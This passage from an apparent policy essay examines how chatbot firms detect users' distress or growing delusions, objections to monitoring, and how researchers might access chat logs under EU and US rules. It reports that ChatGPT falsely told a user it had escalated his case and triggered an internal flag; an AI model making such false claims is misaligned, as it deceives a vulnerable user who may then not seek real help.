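OpenAI already acts on some signals without waiting for such a study, and one of the simplest is how long a session lasts. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company's joint trial with MIT led safety researchers to suggest nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some at the company considered the trial too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not act on the idea for months. At that time, according to the same article in the Khaleej Times, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud and foreign influence operations but did not yet search conversations for psychological distress.

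ChatGPT now sometimes suggests a break after extended use. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) also describes a router that can pass sensitive conversations to a different model. One advantage of a router is that a false alarm may do little harm, perhaps only making the reply slower or more cautious.

Another measure addresses signs of danger spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. In long test conversations, the changes to ChatGPT improved the rate of safe replies by 50% when the subject was suicide and self-harm and by 16% when it was harming others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively.

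OpenAI again gives no starting rates, and it tested the system on deliberately difficult conversations, so the results don't show how often the system raises false alarms in ordinary use. Users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries do little harm on average. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors.

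OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users choose someone for OpenAI to alert if the user appears to be at serious risk of self-harm. When an automated system detects this risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send a brief message, which contains no chat details. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour, but the announcement doesn't report how many alerts are wrong or how many crises the system misses. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on the failures of a similar system for teenagers.

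Human review is also hard to expand. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the detector in the base-rate example would raise about 7 million alarms daily. If each took five minutes to check, the company would need about 75,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

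Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could review flagged chats and join the conversation themselves, because many of their participants had repeated crises and giving out a crisis-line number may not help everyone. This would be practical only if a far more precise detector flagged the chats.

The safety summaries and alerts aren't designed to catch a growing false belief, but existing tools might detect some cases. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. This is a single case, examined afterward, and it doesn't show how often the tools would flag the chats of someone who was well.

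Brooks had tried to alert OpenAI himself by telling ChatGPT that the company needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT promised to escalate the conversation and said his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag. Adler says these claims were false. A user who wrongly believes that a chatbot has reported a problem may not look for a person who can help.

### Objections to monitoring

Many people dislike the idea of a company searching their private conversations for signs of illness. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the reaction when OpenAI disclosed that human reviewers could report threats against others to the police. Techdirt argues that demands to hold companies liable for suicides push them towards this kind of surveillance. Monitoring could also defeat its purpose if people in distress stop confiding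 in a chatbot or move to one with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI says it will use automated systems for detection and that only serious misuse and critical risks may reach a small team of reviewers. It also plans to encrypt conversations so that even the company can't access them. That would protect users but make it harder for anyone to check whether the automated system was right.

Akpinar and colleagues propose another approach, analysing only the chatbot's replies. This exposes less of what users write, but a reply such as "I'm sorry your husband left" still reveals some of it. They also propose testing detectors on synthetic and research data instead of having staff read customers' chats, and they warn against using a detector's flag to judge any individual.

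Focusing on the chatbot's replies does more to answer the objection about stigma. If most alarms are wrong, many healthy people would have a record of "possible psychosis" and might reasonably worry about who could see it. A company can stop its chatbot from claiming to be conscious or confirming that strangers are following someone without deciding whether the user is ill or labeling them.

Religious beliefs are harder to classify. The model's instructions in *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) include "God told me I am chosen to save humanity" as an example of both a religious and a grandiose delusion. A clinician might reach the same conclusion, but only after asking about the person's faith, community and recent behavior. Mehta and colleagues judge how plausible a belief is "relative to shared reality", but people of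 different faiths disagree about some of what is real. A change in the person's behavior, such as going without sleep or giving up work for a mission, would be better evidence than the belief alone.

Fiction causes similar mistakes. When Akpinar and colleagues applied their LLM judge to Replika conversations from Reddit, it flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body. About 77% of the flagged replies contained actions between asterisks, a common way to narrate role-play, compared with 25% of the rest. Mehta and colleagues tell their annotator to ignore narrative and jokes, which should prevent many such errors. But a detector that ignored every story would have missed the early conversations of the participant who started by writing fiction and came to believe that the character was real.

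## What access researchers have and what they would need

Nobody outside the chatbot companies can currently assemble the data needed for a study that follows healthy people until some of them are harmed. The companies don't have all of it either, because chat logs don't record who was later hospitalized.

### The data an answer requires

To follow people across conversations, researchers need a stable pseudonymous identifier, a code that stays the same for one account without revealing whose it is. WildChat's hashed IP addresses are a poor substitute because a person's IP address can change, and the original address can sometimes be recovered from the hash. There are only about 4.3 billion possible traditional (IPv4) addresses, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match unless the service mixed in a secret key. A code made from the account number and a secret key would avoid both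 problems.

Researchers also need the time of every message, so that they can spot sleepless nights and cut off a log before a crisis.

The model version and memory settings matter because they affect what information the chatbot received. Memory carries details from one conversation into the next, so a user may type only "hello" in a new thread while the model also receives a note about the user's secret theory. Existing records often lack these details. Mehta and colleagues could not determine which model eight of the 19 people who reported harm had used.

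As in the prospective study outlined earlier, researchers would need to collect outcomes, with consent, from surveys, clinical interviews or health records. They would also need a comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well.

Researchers would also need borderline cases, such as someone who believed in a discovery for two days and then dropped it. A test without such cases makes a detector look better than it is. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 users become delusional, 2,000 come close, and the rest never do. If a detector flags 90% of the first group, 40% of the second and 1% of the third, about 5% of the users it flags are delusional. Researchers who had tested it only on delusional and ordinary users would have expected about 8%.

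| Source | One person over time | Message times | Model and memory | Outcomes | Comparison and borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | No | No | Model only | None | Impossible to identify |
| WildChat | Only through a hashed IP address | Yes | Model only | None | Impossible to identify |
| Donated ChatGPT histories | Yes | Yes | Model only | Questionnaires in some studies | Many ordinary users, but few with rare harms |
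| Logs of the 19 people who reported harm | Yes, if complete | Missing from some | Model unknown for eight people | Participants' own accounts | Neither |
| Companies' published analyses | Mostly totals | Mostly totals | Seldom reported | A survey in one study | Possible to select, but only internally |
| Hospital records | Yes, for treatment | No | Seldom | Diagnoses and treatment | Some patients who used chatbots harmlessly |

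Someone has to link the hospitals' records of patient outcomes to the companies' chat logs. The possible ways to do this differ mainly in who controls the data and who can check the results.

### What each route allows

Open release gives outside researchers the most freedom. Anyone can download WildChat, relabel it and show that an earlier analysis was wrong. But nobody can recall a dataset once people have copied it, and users who agree to publication beforehand may be less candid. Open release would be hard to justify for years of someone's most personal conversations.

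Donation lets users decide whether to share their conversations and lets researchers add a questionnaire, but other researchers usually can't check the work. Karnam and colleagues have published their code, but they don't share the donated conversations with third parties and will delete them within three years of the project's end. That is a reasonable promise to donors, but it means nobody will be able to relabel the conversations with a better annotator after they are deleted. An export also contains only past conversations, so a study that follows people over time would have to keep asking them for new files.

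A company could also run an analysis designed by outside researchers, who would write the definitions, the annotator's instructions and the statistical plan. The company would return only totals, so the analysis could cover hundreds of millions of users without any text leaving the company. The researchers would have to trust the company to run the analysis as agreed, although they could test part of it by supplying artificial conversations whose correct labels only they know. The contract would also need to let them publish results that embarrass the company, because otherwise the public would see only the favorable results.

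In a secure room, which may be a physical office or a remote computer system, researchers run their own code on the conversations but can't take the data away. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) provides for this under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. Either the company or a third party can run the system, and the company can't restrict which analytical tools researchers use unless the regulator's request says so. Researchers could therefore use their own annotator and, if the rules allowed it, read a sample of conversations to measure its errors, which they can't do with a table of totals.

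Staff would still have to check every result before it left the room. If one table shows 12 users with signs of psychosis in a small town, and an updated table shows 11 after one person deletes their account, anyone who knows about the deletion could infer that this person was one of the 12.

Mehta and colleagues plan to release their yes-or-no labels and the scripts for their statistical model, but no transcripts. Other researchers could fit a different model to the labels but couldn't check whether the labels are right, which is a serious limitation given the annotator's error rate. The files will also lack timestamps. A partial remedy from medical research is to shift all of a person's dates by the same random number of weeks, which hides the calendar dates but keeps the intervals between them, the time of day and the day of the week.

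Moore and colleagues propose adverse-event reporting, which would collect individual cases rather than data on whole populations. Doctors, patients and manufacturers already report suspected side effects of drugs this way. A similar system for chatbots could reveal a new kind of harm before it was common enough to show up in a survey. If the user agreed, a report could also prompt the company to preserve the log, the model version and the memory settings before they disappeared.

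Reports can't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. If reports doubled in the month after a newspaper story about chatbot delusions, that could mean more people were harmed or more people had learned where to report harm. Reports also can't establish that the chatbot caused the harm, just as a report of a drug's side effect doesn't prove that the drug caused it.

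| Route | Who controls access | What outsiders can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Nobody, after publication | Read, relabel and reanalyse everything | No way to undo a privacy breach |
| Donation | The user, then the research team | Link logs to questionnaires or interviews | Small, self-selected samples |
| Company-run analysis | The company | Set the questions and receive totals | Little chance to check the labels |
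| Secure room | The company or a third party, under a regulator's or contract's terms | Run their own code and perhaps read samples | Slow and expensive |
| Labels without text | The research team, before release | Test other statistical models | No way to correct the labels |
| Adverse-event reporting | Whoever receives the reports | Find rare and new kinds of harm | No base rate |

### Whether EU law reaches private chats

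On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The category covers search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to users' mental well-being.

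The designation also brings OpenAI under Article 40 of the DSA, which gives researchers two kinds of access. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU or check what a company does about them. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, and researchers at nonprofits can use it too. It doesn't cover private conversations, so it would at best help with chats that users have published through shared links.

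It is also not yet clear whether Article 40(4) covers ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function are only part of its EU user base. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate search from chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. But they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, a precedent that could favor a narrower reading.

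In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026) considers the designation defensible but says some of the DSA's rules don't fit chatbots well. The law was written for services that distribute other people's content, while a chatbot also produces its own. When he commented in early September, the Commission had published only a short announcement, not the decision.

The answer matters a great deal for research on false beliefs. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to search the web for papers on faster-than-light travel, then spends five hours discussing his own theory with it. On a narrow reading, researchers might get the search and its results but not the discussion that followed.

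If the law does cover the chats, researchers could use it to get much of the data that the table of sources shows as missing. The delegated regulation's examples of data they can request include individual users' engagement histories, the content those users saw, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a feature. If OpenAI has tested its break reminders this way, the results could show whether the reminders reduce late-night use, and the random assignment would rule out differences in who received them as an explanation.

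Commercial interests don't automatically justify refusing researchers access. A company can ask to provide the data in a more secure way. It can also object that it doesn't have the data or can't read them because of encryption. If OpenAI carries out its plan to encrypt conversations, it would have a valid reason to turn researchers away.

Researchers using Article 40(4) would not need each user's consent. The regulation refers to other grounds in EU privacy law, such as the public interest and scientific research. The sample would therefore include people too embarrassed to donate their chats, which would avoid the main weakness of donation. But the data would not include questionnaires or medical records. To link those to the chats, researchers would still have to find the users and ask them.

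### How Article 40 has worked so far

Researchers have been able to apply for data under Article 40(4) since October 2025, but mostly from social media, because ChatGPT was not yet covered. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that nobody had yet obtained data.

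Regulators had approved no applications for non-public data by 16 September, according to Bruns (2026), whose *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* summarises a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Vermeulen and Lemoine, however, say that AlgorithmWatch is already using its vetted access to investigate Google. AlgorithmWatch's press release describes a request for data but doesn't mention Google supplying any.

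The application process is demanding. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request for TikTok data on political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened and were rejected about 80 working days later. Their application failed five of the seven criteria, including data security and the justification for the data and period requested.

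Goanta and Iamnitchi work full time at two Dutch universities, but they could not even prove that they were university researchers because their documents were in the wrong language. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, but the decision fell to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because TikTok's European base is in Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says that it assesses documents only in English or Irish. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise treating an application as a legal procedure that a whole university has to prepare, including its lawyers and its data protection and security staff.

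OpenAI's European company is also in Ireland. If the regulator took as long over a request for ChatGPT data, a team that applied at the beginning of January 2027 would hear back in late April or early May. OpenAI could then ask for changes to the request, and mediation could follow.

Chat histories would probably raise harder privacy questions than TikTok posts. In the donated histories that Karnam and colleagues studied, health was the most common topic, at 10.1%, and EU law gives health data special protection. Researchers would also have to explain why they couldn't use another source. They could reasonably answer that donated samples leave some people out.

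Article 40 applies only to designated services (European Commission, 2025). ChatGPT is the first chatbot built on a language model to come under these rules, and Mast expects others with search functions to follow once they have enough users. Companion apps are less likely to qualify. Moore and colleagues cite a figure of more than 40 million Replika users in 2025. Even if all of them lived in the EU and used the app every month, Replika would fall short of the threshold for designation. The law may therefore never apply to some of the services where emotional reliance is most common.

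### What American states and regulators collect

American laws on companion chatbots focus on safety measures and give researchers no right to see conversations. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and must not contain personal information. New York's law requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person, but doesn't require a similar annual report.

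The California figures will be hard to interpret. A company that reports 50,000 referrals may have more users in distress than one that reports 5,000, or it may just have more users or a more sensitive detector. The count also can't show how many people received several referrals, whether anyone called the number they were given, or how often the system missed someone. The law doesn't require companies to report anything about false beliefs.

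In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers. The agency can compel answers that academics could not obtain. But companies' responses to such orders are normally confidential, so researchers may learn only what the agency publishes in a general report.

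### Logs obtained through lawsuits

Courts can force companies to hand over conversations. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to the New York Times and other plaintiffs in a copyright case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

That is about four times as many conversations as WildChat-4.8M contains. If severe reality distortion potential were as common in them as in the Claude study, about 15,000 would have it. But the plaintiffs wanted the logs to find out whether ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and a protective order limits who may see them and for what purpose. The sample also consists of individual conversations, so it would rarely include enough from one person to show how that person's belief grew.

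Suits over psychological harm involve more relevant material. Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the attorneys general accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe and allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

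These cases could reveal chat logs and also internal documents, such as the error rates of OpenAI's detectors or unpublished test results. However, a judge may keep this evidence sealed, or the parties may settle before anyone presents it in public. The evidence that does become public will be selective, because a plaintiff's lawyer has reason to quote the page on which ChatGPT called a client a genius but not the 40 pages on which it advised him to see a doctor.

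### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently shown that companies can let outsiders work with confidential material. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

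Neither arrangement is known to cover users' conversations. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November concerned how much AI speeds up the company's own research, which can be studied without reading anyone's chats. The agreements are still useful precedents because they address one of the main objections to company-run analysis, that the company controls what is published. An evaluator with similar rights could rerun a company's annotator on a new sample of conversations and publish the annotator's error rates without releasing any of the conversations.

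Such an evaluator would need different skills and stricter privacy rules, because it would handle users' conversations rather than a company's model details, and a leak would harm those users. Both agreements are also voluntary, so a company that offers access to its models can still decline to open its chat logs.

### The case for keeping conversations private

Removing names does not make a long chat history anonymous. Suppose a woman in a city of 500,000 people mentions over several months that she is a dentist, has twins and moved there from Portugal. If one resident in 2,000 is a dentist, about 250 people fit the first detail. If one in 50 of those has twins, about five are left. If one in 100 comes from Portugal, anyone who fits all three details is almost certainly her. Software that removes only identifiers such as names, addresses and phone numbers would leave all three details in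 place.

The identifier that researchers most need, a stable code for each user, also makes users easier to identify. If three separate conversations mention being a dentist, having twins and being an immigrant, they could come from three different people. A shared code would show that they came from one woman, and would link her to everything else she wrote, including messages about her marriage. Using a different code for each study would stop people from joining two datasets by their codes, but it wouldn't hide what a single user's history reveals.

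Released logs have already exposed personal details, as Mireshghallah and colleagues found in WildChat. WildChat's users had agreed to publication, but the people they wrote about, such as a boss, sister or former partner, had not.

Donation doesn't solve this problem either. Asking everyone mentioned in a chat for consent would often be impossible and could do harm, for instance by telling a violent husband that his wife had discussed him with a chatbot. Researchers can reduce the risk by replacing names and descriptions of other people before anyone reads the text, but they would lose some information, such as who a delusion is about when a user believes that an impostor has replaced his sister.

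People may also confide in a chatbot because they assume that no person will read what they write. For several months in 2025, the court in the New York Times case required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, which few of them could have expected. The judges later decided that removing identifying details and imposing a protective order were enough to protect the 20 million conversations, but a user might disagree. Research without individual consent, which Article 40(4) would permit, could strengthen the feeling that nothing typed into a chatbot is private.

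Giving independent researchers access to these conversations adds risk, even though companies already scan them for their own purposes. Every additional copy or reader creates another opportunity for a leak, and a company's existing access doesn't give users a reason to accept more. Supporters of research access usually argue that the added risk is small and that the research could prevent serious harm. They are partly right, because letting a program label conversations inside a secure room exposes far less than publishing them.

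Consent is especially difficult in research on delusions. Moore and colleagues accepted chat logs from family members as well as users, so relatives may have supplied some of the 19 logs they studied. A person in a psychotic episode may not be able to judge what sharing a chat history involves. Someone who agreed while well might later believe that the researchers are part of a conspiracy and withdraw. The researchers would have to respect that decision, even though they would lose the kind of case they had waited years for.

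Lawyers could also seek data from research archives. In a custody dispute, for example, a spouse's lawyer might want years of late-night conversations about the children. American researchers can protect such data with a Certificate of Confidentiality, which generally bars them from disclosing identifiable information in court without the participant's consent. The certificate does not cover the copy that the company keeps.

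A panel of users who agreed to have their conversations sent directly to a secure room run by a third party would meet many of these objections. Participants could agree in advance to interviews and to the use of their medical records, exclude particular conversations, and leave at any time. The company would have to supply the model versions and memory settings, and could run the same annotator on all its users' conversations to estimate how common each signal is. The panel would still miss people who refuse to take part. The company's totals could show whether those people's conversations look different from the panel's, but not whether those people came to harm.
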